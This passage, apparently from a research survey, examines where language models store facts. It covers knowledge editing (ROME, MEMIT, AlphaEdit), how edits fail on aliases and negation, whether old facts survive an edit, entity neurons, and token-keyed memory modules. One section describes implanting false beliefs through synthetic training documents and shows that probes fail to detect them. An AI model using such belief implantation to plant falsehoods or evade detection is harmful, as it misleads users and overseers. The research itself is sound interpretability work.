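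These are percentages for GPT-J, with scores on ordinary paraphrases for comparison. The last row is for IKE, a method that puts the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights.

| Method | Paraphrase | Alias | Reversed question | One-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 94.9 | 37.4 | 46.4 | 50.9 |
| MEMIT | 87.2 | 27.7 | 47.7 | 52.7 |
| New fact in the prompt | 99.9 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 55.4 |

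GPT-J scored about 50% on the one-hop test after a ROME edit, and it did hardly better when its prompt stated the fact. Most of the shortfall therefore probably reflects the model's limited ability to combine two facts, not a defect in the edit. The same comparison is less useful for the other two tests, because there the prompt contains the answer and the model may just copy it.

The alias scores are the most damaging to ROME. Paraphrases usually reword the relation but keep the subject's name, so a paraphrase score of 95% shows only that the edit still works when the words around the name change. When the name itself changed, about three in five edits failed, as expected for an edit keyed to the activations at the end of a name.

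*Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) found similar limits in models that handle both English and Chinese. Every method scored below 60% on portability, and edits in one language were hard to transfer to the other. The study concludes that most methods memorise superficial changes in wording.

Changing one fact should also change related facts, and researchers call these further changes ripple effects. Holmov and colleagues, citing Cohen and colleagues among others, give the example of moving France's capital to Lyon, which should change the answers to many related questions. Current edits don't produce these changes. This failure is evidence against the idea that an edit installs a coherent belief, but it is weaker evidence about storage, because a model might store "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "the Space Needle is in Washington State" as separate associations.

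### What the success scores counted

Even the high scores on the edited questions depended partly on how researchers measured them. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions from ordinary question-answering datasets. Six editing methods averaged about 96% under the usual scoring, but only 38.5% when the edited Llama 2 wrote its own answers and another model judged them.

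Part of the gap comes from a practice called teacher forcing. To check for the answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test feeds the model the correct earlier tokens before it predicts each new one. A model that would have started with "Albert" loses credit for the first token but is then given "Wilhelm Conrad", which makes "Röntgen" easy to guess. The usual scoring also cuts the output off at the length of the right answer, which hides anything the model would have written next. One edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating it. With only the question as the prompt, letting Llama 3 stop by itself reduced ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8%.

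The average across the six methods understates how well ROME works, though. It is pulled down by two methods that store new facts in added components instead of changing the original weights, which scored 1.2% and 21.6%. A refined version of ROME scored 58.5% on the same questions and 83.6% on CounterFact. Single edits with ROME therefore usually work, but less often than the older scores implied. After 1,000 successive edits with ROME, the model answered only about one question in a thousand correctly. This is a serious practical problem, but it is weak evidence about where the facts were stored, because accumulated damage would ruin the answers under any of the three accounts.

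### "Is" and "is not"

An edit could add anything from a fact to a bare link between a name and a word. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these by adding a negation. After editing the model to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, they had it complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also did the reverse, editing the model to say "English" after "is not" and testing it with "is". The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama 3, edited with MEMIT, produced the new answer.

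| Dataset | Edit and test both positive | Positive edit, negated test | Negated edit, positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

A model that applied the edit according to the meaning of the sentence would score low in the last two columns. On three of the four datasets, the edited model usually gave the new answer in these cases too, and eight other editing methods had similar results. Liu and colleagues compare these edits to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to a picture makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Both methods look for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, and that goal doesn't require an edit to fit the meaning of the sentence.

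The design of the editing methods explains much of the result. The methods write the change at "Darrieux", before the model has processed "is" or "is not", so the key is the same for both edits. Only later layers can take the negation into account, and nothing in the edit makes them do so.

The study has no baseline for unedited models, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to the edits. If a model often completes "is not" with "French" before any edit, it has a general problem with negation. The figure for Wiki-CounterFact is also hard to reconcile with the claim that all the methods collapse. Liu and colleagues connect that dataset's results to its lower rate of successful edits, but a fall from 77.5% to 6.2% is much too large for that to explain, and it indicates that the edited model did respond to the word "not" on this dataset.

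Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. With MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, Llama 3 answered "true" 64.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 only 37.3%, although both had given the new answer in more than 93% of cases when completing the sentence. They treat this as a further failure, but the Llama result could also mean that the edits did more than link a word to a name, though they seem to have done much less than teach the model a fact. The test excluded statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, so most of the 64.6% should be changes of verdict caused by the edit. There is no obvious reason why an edit that only promoted the word "English" would also promote the word "true".

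### What happens to the old answer

ROME and MEMIT could succeed by destroying the old association or by drowning it out. To find out which, Holmov and colleagues looked for a way to undo many different edits by removing the same few weights. They trained a mask $K$, a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix $\hat W$, and multiplied the two entry by entry:

$$W_{\text{masked}} = \hat W \odot K .$$

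A zero in the mask removes the whole weight, both its original value and the change made by the edit. Training favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one and kept the model's outputs close to those of the unedited model. It penalised masks that removed more than about a tenth of the weights. For ROME, Holmov and colleagues trained one mask on 3,000 separate edits and tested it on 1,700 others. In the table, "restored" means that the original answer became more probable than the new one. The last column counts cases in which the model's top prediction returned to what it was before the edit.

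| Method and model | Weights removed | Restored, training edits | Restored, unseen edits | Same top prediction, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

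Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases, and usually in fewer than 2%.

The results on unseen edits matter most because the mask can't have supplied the answers. It can only delete weights, and it was trained without these facts. The answers must have survived in the rest of the model or in what remained of the edited layer. The ROME masks also restored 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2 for ten relations left out of training, which a learned preference for common answers to the ten training relations would not explain.

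Holmov and colleagues then applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits depend on the weights the mask removes. This holds for most edits, but more than a third still succeeded, so ROME must have other ways to change an answer.

To see how the edits work, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs raise the score of an answer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer contribute about 35 times as much to the new answer as that layer normally contributes to a true one. This larger contribution caused attention in later layers to raise the new answer's score further, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. The mask removed the edited layer's extra contribution and most of the extra contribution from attention. On this basis, they say that edits suppress the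 old fact rather than overwrite it.

GPT-2 XL also gave edited facts much higher probabilities than ordinary ones. The original answers averaged 4.5% before editing, and the new answers averaged 86.6% after ROME. If ROME had simply replaced one stored entry with another of the same kind, we would expect the new answer to be about as probable as the old one had been. In Llama 3.2, even the new answers averaged only about 0.02%, so the same comparison is hard to interpret there.

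The survival of the old fact weakens the original argument from editing, because it means a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored. It also weakens Niu and colleagues' argument from edits that fail to spread. If ROME only adds a stronger signal that overrides the original fact, its failures show the limits of that signal, not what the original weights held. A fact that comes back after an edit must be stored somewhere, but the mask can't show whether it is in other feed-forward layers, attention, or the subject's embedding.

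The role of attention in these edits supports Niu and colleagues' argument that an explanation must cover more than feed-forward layers. It also fits the account in which attention extracts an answer from the information that earlier layers have added at the subject's name. It gives less support to the idea that feed-forward layers merely select among signals, because here a feed-forward layer supplies a strong new signal and attention carries it forward.

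### When edited models change back

An edited model can also return to its old answer without any further change to its weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if it passes the standard tests but fails in certain contexts. In their example, an edit updates the name of the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model answers correctly, but it gives the old name when the prompt begins with the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

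They traced the return of the old answer mainly to particular attention heads in later layers, which bring it to the last position of the prompt. Feed-forward layers at that position tended to reduce the old answer's probability. At the subject's name, the extra context weakened the new answer but did little to strengthen the old one.

This may be further evidence that the old fact survives, but all the contexts Xie and colleagues used involve the old answer. They repeat it, summarise its Wikipedia article or ask a question that contains it. Attention heads can copy words from earlier in a prompt, so some of the reversals could be copying. The mask is better evidence of survival because it brings back answers that the prompt never mentions. Their results do show that mentioning the old answer can be enough to reverse an edit, which one wouldn't expect if the model had come to treat the new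 statement as a fact.

### Teaching a fact with documents

If editing causes these failures, a model should do better when it learns a false fact in a way closer to its original training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of giving a false fact to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The first was a persuasive prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer method related to MEMIT that also treats a weight matrix as a store of keys and values. The third was to train Llama on 40,000 documents written by a language model, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The documents were set in a world where the fact is true and included news articles, textbooks and academic papers.

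The 24 false facts ranged from plausible news to obvious errors. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Llama then had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate the maintenance budget of bakeries, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each response fitted the true temperature or the false one. Slocum and colleagues also challenged the false fact, either by telling Llama that its training had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles, or by having another model argue against the fact over four turns.

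After training on documents, the model usually applied the fact in indirectly related tasks and defended it when challenged. A persuasive prompt also affected how the model did these tasks, but the model often gave the fact up under pressure. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, and the model often learned only one aspect of the fact.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to editing. Each fact came with several paragraphs of background, which Slocum and colleagues had to break into single sentences with a subject and a new object. That format works for "the capital of France is Rome" but not for the narrow margin by which Kansas voted on an abortion amendment. If a sentence left out the context, the model couldn't connect it with the others. If it included the context, the key at the end of the subject also encoded all the extra words. Writing many versions of each edit didn't consistently help.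 Document training also used about 20 million tokens per fact, far more data than an editing method normally uses.

A comparison within document training is more informative because the method and the amount of data stay the same. Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the background text. Llama did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that required it to use the fact indirectly. So a model can learn to state a fact without learning to use it, and whether it learns to use it depends largely on how varied the training text is. An edit optimised on a few versions of one sentence is based on even less varied text.

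Document training doesn't reliably erase the old fact either. After training on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it correctly called the law false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. The model evidently kept both versions, and the task determined which one it used. More plausible false claims were harder to distinguish from real facts. The researchers trained linear classifiers to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements using the activations of a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The classifiers failed on all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended, and on three of the five about earlier events.

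These results are evidence against the claim that a language model's weights can hold only habits of word production, because a habit of writing "450" after "bake the cake at" wouldn't by itself change an estimate of how long ovens last. But the training wasn't limited to feed-forward layers, so the results can't show that those layers hold the fact.

They also rule out the explanation that editing fails because a rank-one change like ROME's is too simple to carry a full fact. Slocum and colleagues repeated the document training with adapters, small trainable additions to a model's matrices, and restricted each addition to rank one. After one pass through the documents, the model did much worse than with larger adapters, but after ten passes the fact took hold strongly. Adapters normally change many matrices throughout a model, whereas ROME changes one. Training a single feed-forward matrix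 on the same documents would separate the effect of the training text from that of spreading the change across layers, and would directly test whether one such layer can hold a fact that the model can use.

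## Whether neurons respond to meanings or to strings of tokens

Neurons that respond only to token patterns should respond to one name for a thing but not to other names that share no tokens with it. Researchers can test this in an unedited model, so the results don't depend on what an edit adds to the weights.

### One neuron for one entity

The strongest evidence for neurons that respond to meaning comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for entity cells, single feed-forward neurons that each respond to one person, place or other named thing. The idea comes from neuroscience, where a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

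To find Donald Trump's cell, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to a standard score $z$, which measures how far it lies from the neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts. They then ranked the neurons by a stability score:

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

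A neuron with $z$ values of 8, 10 and 12 scores 61. One with values of 2, 10 and 18 has the same mean but scores only 15, because its response depends more on the rest of the prompt. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate cell.

Yona and colleagues did this for 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and about half a million feed-forward neurons. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also everyday words.

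A search like this always returns a top neuron, so finding 200 candidates for 200 entities is not evidence that those neurons matter. The search also used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron could score highly just because its two activations happened to be nearly equal. The evidence that the neurons matter comes from experiments that changed their activations.

In the first test, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by factors as low as −3. Multiplying Barack Obama's cell by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of its normal level, while recall about Trump stayed at 99.6%. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this test, meaning that suppressing them substantially reduced recall for their own entity without disrupting the model in general. Yona and colleagues conclude that the cells are necessary for recall. But a factor of −3 makes a cell subtract three times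 what it normally adds, rather than just removing its contribution. This could push the model away from Obama even if other neurons could have identified him without the cell.

In the second test, the reverse of the first, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average activations of many entities. Then they activated one cell. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, and counted a success if the first token of a right answer was among the model's top five predictions. The model succeeded on 63.3% of the questions with the correct cell, compared with 1.8% with another entity's cell or with the average alone. Using several cells per entity instead of one hardly improved the results.

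This result is striking for a single neuron, but the setup favoured it. All 109 questions concerned entities whose cells had passed the suppression test. The researchers also chose the activation strength separately for each entity, from nine settings of up to 200 times the normal difference from the average. They acknowledge that this may make the results optimistic.

### Other names for the same thing

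The most important finding for this dispute is that the search returned the same neuron for different forms of a name. Most variant spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to neuron 10941 in layer 2. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, and so did the name of Paris in several languages. A misspelling may share some tokens with the original, but a name in another script shares none, so a neuron that only detects a particular string of tokens could not respond to the name in both scripts.

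These demonstrations cover few entities, and the full list of cells includes some that seem to depend on the last word of the name. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a cell, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Related meanings could explain why a country and its former empire share a cell, but they are a weaker explanation for a city and a person. The last word can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells. The list also includes films called *Cars*, *Up* and *Seven*, whose cells passed the suppression test. Nothing in a prompt like "The origin of Cars" indicates a film, so that cell may respond to an ordinary word.

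The effects were also much weaker outside the Qwen family. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, but it was derived from the base model. The table gives the number of entities whose cells passed each test, using up to five cells per entity in the second test.

| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
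| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four models from other families, the top cell stayed the same for only 30% to 50% of the variant names, abbreviations and translations. Their candidate cells were also spread over more layers and tended to be deeper in the network. Single neurons that identify an entity are therefore not a general feature of language models. Yona and colleagues suggest that Qwen's training data may explain why it differs.

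### Whether the cell holds the facts

Activating the Obama neuron lets the model name his wife, but the neuron may not store her name. It adds the same value vector to the residual stream whichever question follows, and only the vector's scale varies. That vector could contain codes for Obama's wife, birthplace and party, like the subject vectors that Ravfogel and colleagues studied. It could also contain only enough to identify him, with later layers supplying the rest.

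Yona and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe the cells as access points to facts spread across the network. The position of the cells fits this, because another 25 feed-forward layers process the vector at X after a cell in layer 2 is activated. Geva and colleagues found that attributes accumulate there as a subject passes through the layers. One could distinguish the two explanations by activating the cell while blocking the later feed-forward outputs at X. If the model still named Michelle Obama, the cell's value would have to contain her name in some form.

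If the cells only identify entities, they are good evidence that some neurons respond to more than strings, but they don't show whether the later layers store facts about Obama or a list of words that tend to appear near his name.

If different names for a person activate the same entity cell, a neuron in an early layer, then an edit in a later layer should carry over from one name to another. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction. In GPT-J, about three in five ROME edits failed when the test used an alias, but GPT-J was not among the seven models searched for entity cells. Its aliases may never converge on a shared cell, or they may share a cell but still produce different keys in the layer that ROME edits. Repeating the alias test in Qwen2.5-7B, for entities whose cells are known, would help to decide between these explanations.

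### The same fact in many languages

Languages with different scripts provide a cleaner test than aliases because they rule out shared tokens. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found language-independent knowledge neurons shared by English and Chinese, but these are mixed evidence that neurons respond to meanings. The study's success score divides the neurons' effect on the target fact by their effect on an unrelated fact, then adds the ratios for suppressing and amplifying the neurons. Neurons that affected both facts equally would score 2. On the English data, the shared neurons scored 2.36 in the multilingual BERT and 2.54 in the multilingual GPT, so they were barely selective. On the Chinese data they scored 7.2 and 8.9, which is much better evidence.

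These neurons were mostly in the last one or two layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that facts independent of language are high-level features, which a model can encode only near its output. But a search for neurons shared by two languages could also easily pick up neurons that influence many predictions, which are common near the output too. The low English scores fit this second explanation.

More recent work makes use of the fact that models often know something in one language and not in another. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked two models the same factual questions in 12 to 42 languages. The models were GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both divide each feed-forward layer into 128 experts and use eight of them for each token. For every question that a model answered correctly in some languages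 and wrongly in others, the researchers looked for the experts responsible as follows:

1. They measured how much each expert contributed in each language, averaged over the whole text, and subtracted its average for that language.
2. They kept the experts that contributed significantly more when the answer was right.
3. They left out experts that ranked highly for many questions, and ignored the first and last few layers.
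4. If more than 25 experts remained, they kept the 25 with the clearest difference.

This left about 20 experts per question in GLM and 17 in Qwen, out of roughly 6,000. The researchers then switched those experts off and asked again. These are the percentages of previously right answers that became wrong:

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for this question | 48.0 | 35.5 |
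| Those found for another question | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| The same number at random | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The second row is the important comparison, because disabling these experts did hardly more damage to other questions than disabling random ones. Disabling experts that help with factual questions in general would have damaged both kinds of question about equally. The results also suggest that a fact depends on some of the same experts whichever language the question is in, which is hard to explain if the experts respond only to strings.

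The researchers found the experts and tested them in the same languages. A stronger test would be to find a fact's experts using European languages and then switch them off for questions in Chinese and Arabic. In the test they ran, only 18% of the questions in GLM and 12% in Qwen became unanswerable in every language, so the models can retrieve many facts by other routes. Each expert is also a small network with many neurons, and two languages could use different neurons within the same expert.

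Bandarkar and colleagues write that an expert may only support some step in retrieving the facts, and they don't claim that the experts store them. When they tried to make the model use the experts more, its answers did not improve, probably because the experts needed information that earlier layers had not provided.

The method works only because wording matters. If a store responded purely to meaning, it would give the same answer in every language, and there would be nothing to compare. The models fail in some languages, which suggests that wording affects whether a question reaches the stored information, even if that information is shared across languages. Facts that a model knew in more than 80% of the languages were harder to remove, so this evidence mostly concerns facts that the model knows unreliably.

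### Neurons and tables keyed to tokens

The evidence for neurons that respond to strings is equally direct. In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis examined models from Meta's OPT family with up to 66 billion parameters. Many neurons in the early layers responded only to particular tokens or n-grams (short sequences of tokens). These neurons promoted likely next tokens, as Geva and colleagues would have expected, but they also removed information about the token that activated them.

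Neurons that respond to strings are easy to confuse with neurons that respond to meanings, because most things have one usual name. A neuron that detects the string "Space Needle" fires whenever a text mentions the building by that name, and so would a neuron for the building itself. Only testing with an alias or a translation can tell the two apart. It is therefore useful to know how much a model could recall with a memory that responds only to strings.

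Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built such a memory, called Engram, as an extra module in a few of the model's layers. (One of them is Damai Dai, who introduced knowledge neurons.) At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, after merging trivial variants such as "Apple" and "apple". A fixed formula converts each sequence into row numbers in large tables of learned vectors. The module compares the retrieved vectors with the residual stream to compute a gate between 0 and 1, then multiplies the vectors by the gate and adds the result to the stream.

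The gate lets context reduce an entry's influence, but context can't change which entry the module retrieves. The Chinese and English names of a city always become different token sequences. In examples from a 27-billion-parameter model, the gate opened widely at the end of "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way", so the same tables serve both names and set phrases.

When Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram, the memory in a trained model, the model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer. They conclude that Engram is the main repository of the model's knowledge. They also caution that some of the drop may occur because the model never ran without its memory during training. They therefore focused on these two kinds of task, where the results were clearest.

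The collapse shows that this model depended on its memory module, but it doesn't show that a model needs one. For *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish texts printed before 1918, with and without a similar module. In the largest model (349 million parameters, not counting the module), setting the n-gram tables to zero cut the score on a factual quiz from 24.0% to 6.7%. But a model of that size trained without the module scored 23.3%. The models evidently learned to rely on the tables when they had them and on their ordinary weights when they didn't. The same is probably true at larger scale. The 27-billion-parameter Engram model scored 50.7% on TriviaQA, and a model of equal size without the memory scored 48.8%.

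Engram also raised the score on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, from 50.9% to 55.9%, a larger gain than on TriviaQA. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers no longer having to recognise familiar sequences of tokens. The Engram model's vectors for names after five layers most resembled the ordinary model's after about twelve, and a single memory module worked best at the second layer. Both results suggest that the early layers of an ordinary transformer use much of their computation to recognise such sequences, as Voita and colleagues had seen in individual neurons.

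### Facts behind a token address

A memory that responds only to strings could still hold facts. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to rewrite facts in such a memory without changing the rest of the model. They name DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as models that already use this kind of memory. Such edits are difficult because a new wording can retrieve a different entry. For example, "the employer of Alex" retrieves the entry for "of Alex", but a sentence with another word before "Alex" retrieves a different one.

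In a simple version of the edit, the researchers changed only the entries at the subject's name. On the CounterFact dataset, this worked for 99.0% of the original prompts but only 59.1% of paraphrases. Changing the entries at every token was worse, at 40.7%. Their method first has the model write several wordings of the fact, especially with different words before the subject. It then calculates one set of changes that works for all of them, making smaller changes to entries that many other texts use. This raised the score on paraphrases to 97.0%.

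The low scores of the simple edits resemble the failures that Niu and colleagues reported for ROME. Here the cause is certain, because the memory has a separate entry for each string. If storage is keyed to tokens, we should expect an edit not to spread to other wordings. But once the edit covered enough wordings, the model could also use the new fact in questions that require several steps, and it did so nearly three times as often as with the best competing method. The model wrote out its reasoning in this test, so it may have stated the new fact first and then reasoned from its own text, but even then the entry did more than continue one sentence.

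What activates an entry and what the entry contributes are thus separate questions. Niu and colleagues' description fits how Engram finds an entry, since the address is a string of tokens, but the content may be more than a habit of word production. Entity cells, by contrast, seem to respond to meaning, but what they contribute is unknown.

### Feed-forward layers that never see the context

Engram adds a memory to the feed-forward layers, so it can't show directly what those layers do. Two other designs make the feed-forward layers themselves depend on the token.

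Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, changed half of the calculation in a gated layer. STEM keeps the gate term of each neuron's activation but replaces the input term, $x \cdot u_i$, with a number from a table, which depends only on the current token $t$:

$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot g_i) \times U_{t,i}.$$

The gate still depends on the context. In one demonstration, the prompt contained "Country: Spain", but the researchers made the model use the table entries for "Germany" at that position. The model then gave the capital as Berlin. This shows that the table entries influence which country's facts the model retrieves. As with entity cells, though, they may only identify Germany, while other weights supply Berlin. When the researchers put the gate term in the table instead, the model got worse, so a feed-forward layer needs some access to the context.

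Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, went further and removed all context from the feed-forward layers. Every layer's feed-forward network receives the token's original embedding $x_0$ instead of the current stream:

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}(r^{(i-1)}) + \mathrm{FF}(x_0).$$

The network's output for a token is now the same in every sentence, so one can calculate it in advance and store it in a table. Even here, some tokens with related meanings used similar neurons. When the researchers grouped tokens by the neurons they used, personal names formed one cluster and places another.

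To find out what these networks contribute, Jaiswal and colleagues reduced the networks' output in a model with about a billion parameters. They report that this hurt performance more on tasks that rely on recall than on those that rely on reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of their tasks, with the score expected from random guessing.

| Task | Their classification | Guessing | Full output | Half output |
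|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Recall | about 25 | 51.6 | 31.7 |
| HellaSwag | Reasoning | 25 | 37.2 | 33.0 |
| PIQA | Reasoning | 50 | 70.2 | 68.0 |
| Winogrande | Reasoning | 50 | 52.3 | 50.1 |

The drop of only two points on Winogrande is weak evidence for their conclusion because the model was hardly better than guessing to begin with. The model lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only about a tenth on PIQA, which tests physical common sense. That contrast is more convincing. Their recall group also includes LAMBADA, which is a poor measure of stored facts because predicting the last word of a passage depends heavily on the passage itself.

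Removing the context made the model's predictions worse. A MemoryLLM with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary model of the same size. A MemoryLLM with 1.2 billion parameters still had a perplexity of 20.9. Ordinary feed-forward layers must therefore do something useful that depends on context, so one fixed response per token can't fully describe them.

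### Early, middle and late layers

The evidence for strings and the evidence for meanings might come from different layers. Geva and colleagues found shallow patterns in the lower layers of their Wikipedia model and topics in the upper ones, and Voita and colleagues found their n-gram neurons early in the network. If so, Niu and colleagues would be right about the early layers and their opponents would be right about the later ones.

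Entity cells don't fit that division, because in Qwen2.5-7B they are in the first six layers, where one would expect token detectors. Both kinds of neuron can coexist there if early layers convert strings into entities. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier research that translated a model's vector at the word "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text after each layer. The translation described a country in the United Kingdom after the first two layers, a royal title after the fourth, and Diana herself only after the sixth. A neuron that detects "of Wales" would be useful near the start of this process, and a neuron for Diana near the end.

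The upper layers also deal partly with tokens, because the model must finally produce tokens in a particular language. BERT's two neurons for singular and plural words were near the top, and the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small mostly adjusts the probabilities of certain words. A better division may therefore be strings in the first and last layers and meanings in the middle ones.

Bandarkar and colleagues assumed something like this when they left out the first and last few layers, so their results can't confirm it. The experts for a fact were spread fairly evenly across the layers they did search, with a slight concentration in the later part of GLM and no concentration in Qwen.

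The division can also fall within a layer. Jaiswal and colleagues built models in which part of every feed-forward layer takes the residual stream as input and the rest takes only the token. When three eighths of the weights took the stream as input, the model performed nearly as well as an ordinary one of the same total size. A single layer could therefore use most of its weights for fixed responses to tokens and the rest to respond to context, although this doesn't show that ordinary training divides the weights that way.

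Depth is also hard to compare across these studies because they took measurements at different positions. Yona and colleagues recorded neurons at the end of a name, the study of language-independent neurons measured effects on the answer, and Bandarkar and colleagues averaged over the whole text. A direct comparison would require giving one model the same entities under their usual names, aliases and translations, and measuring how many of the active neurons stay the same at each layer and position.

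## Whether grammar and facts use the same machinery

Niu and colleagues found neurons for grammar about as readily as neurons for facts, and suggested that one mechanism might serve both. If so, a developer who rewrites a model's facts is working on the same parts that keep its sentences grammatical. It may be possible to replace the facts without affecting the grammar if the mechanisms are separate.

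### The argument from the brain

Mahowald and colleagues start from evidence that the human brain separates formal competence, which includes grammar, from functional competence, which includes facts. The brain's language network responds to sentences but not to arithmetic, logic or computer code. Brain damage can also impair either ability without the other. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all language, yet some can still play chess and use what they know about the world. People with semantic dementia can still speak but struggle with facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when tested with pictures.

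Mahowald and colleagues infer that a model would also need separate mechanisms, or at least benefit from them, to use language as people do. Developers could build in the division, for instance by attaching a separate memory, or it could emerge during training. Mahowald and colleagues expect it to help particularly with facts, which go out of date and are hard to find and change in a model's weights. They concede that a system without one could in theory behave the same way.

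*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that two abilities can use different mechanisms in an adult brain without having developed separately. Hanna and colleagues point out that some neuroscientists also dispute the evidence for a distinct language network. They add that further training has markedly improved models' reasoning without anyone building such a division into the models, which weakens the case that models need one.

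Models learn the two kinds of competence at different rates. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), the model OLMo 2 passed 80% accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs within 25 billion training tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on questions about a person's false beliefs. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that grammar and vocabulary level off at moderate model sizes, while factual knowledge keeps growing. But a model that stored both in a single memory would probably learn them in the same order, because subject-verb agreement comes up in nearly every sentence and the capital of a small country hardly ever does. Researchers therefore have to look inside the model to find out whether the machinery differs.

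### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues did this in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. They chose five formal and five functional tasks.

| Formal task | Example | Functional task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet → are | Indirect object | Alice and Bob went out. Alice gave water to → Bob |
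| Gendered pronouns | Maria said that → she | Entity tracking | The apple is in Box F. Box F contains the → apple |
| Negative polarity | The customer has → never (not "ever") | Coloured objects | The textbook is orange. What color is it? → orange |
| Word categories | Roses are a type of → flower | Greater-than | From 1842 to 18 → 43 or later |
| Invented words | One trult, two → trults | Capitals | France, whose capital, → Paris |

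For each task, they looked for a circuit that could perform it alone. They treated each attention head and each feed-forward layer as a component, with connections that carry its output to later components. To find which connections matter, they paired prompts that call for different answers, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". If a connection matters for agreement, replacing its signal with the one from the other prompt should change the model's preference for "are" over "is".

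A model has too many connections to test one by one, so Hanna and colleagues estimated the effect of each:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{u,v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_{v}\, m .$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ on the original prompt, and $z'_u$ is its output on the altered prompt. The gradient $\nabla_v m$ measures how quickly the task score $m$ changes with the input to component $v$. The gradient was averaged over several intermediate points, as in the search for knowledge neurons.

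They then built each circuit from the connections with the largest estimated effects, whether helpful or harmful, and stopped when it recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The measure of recovery, called faithfulness, is

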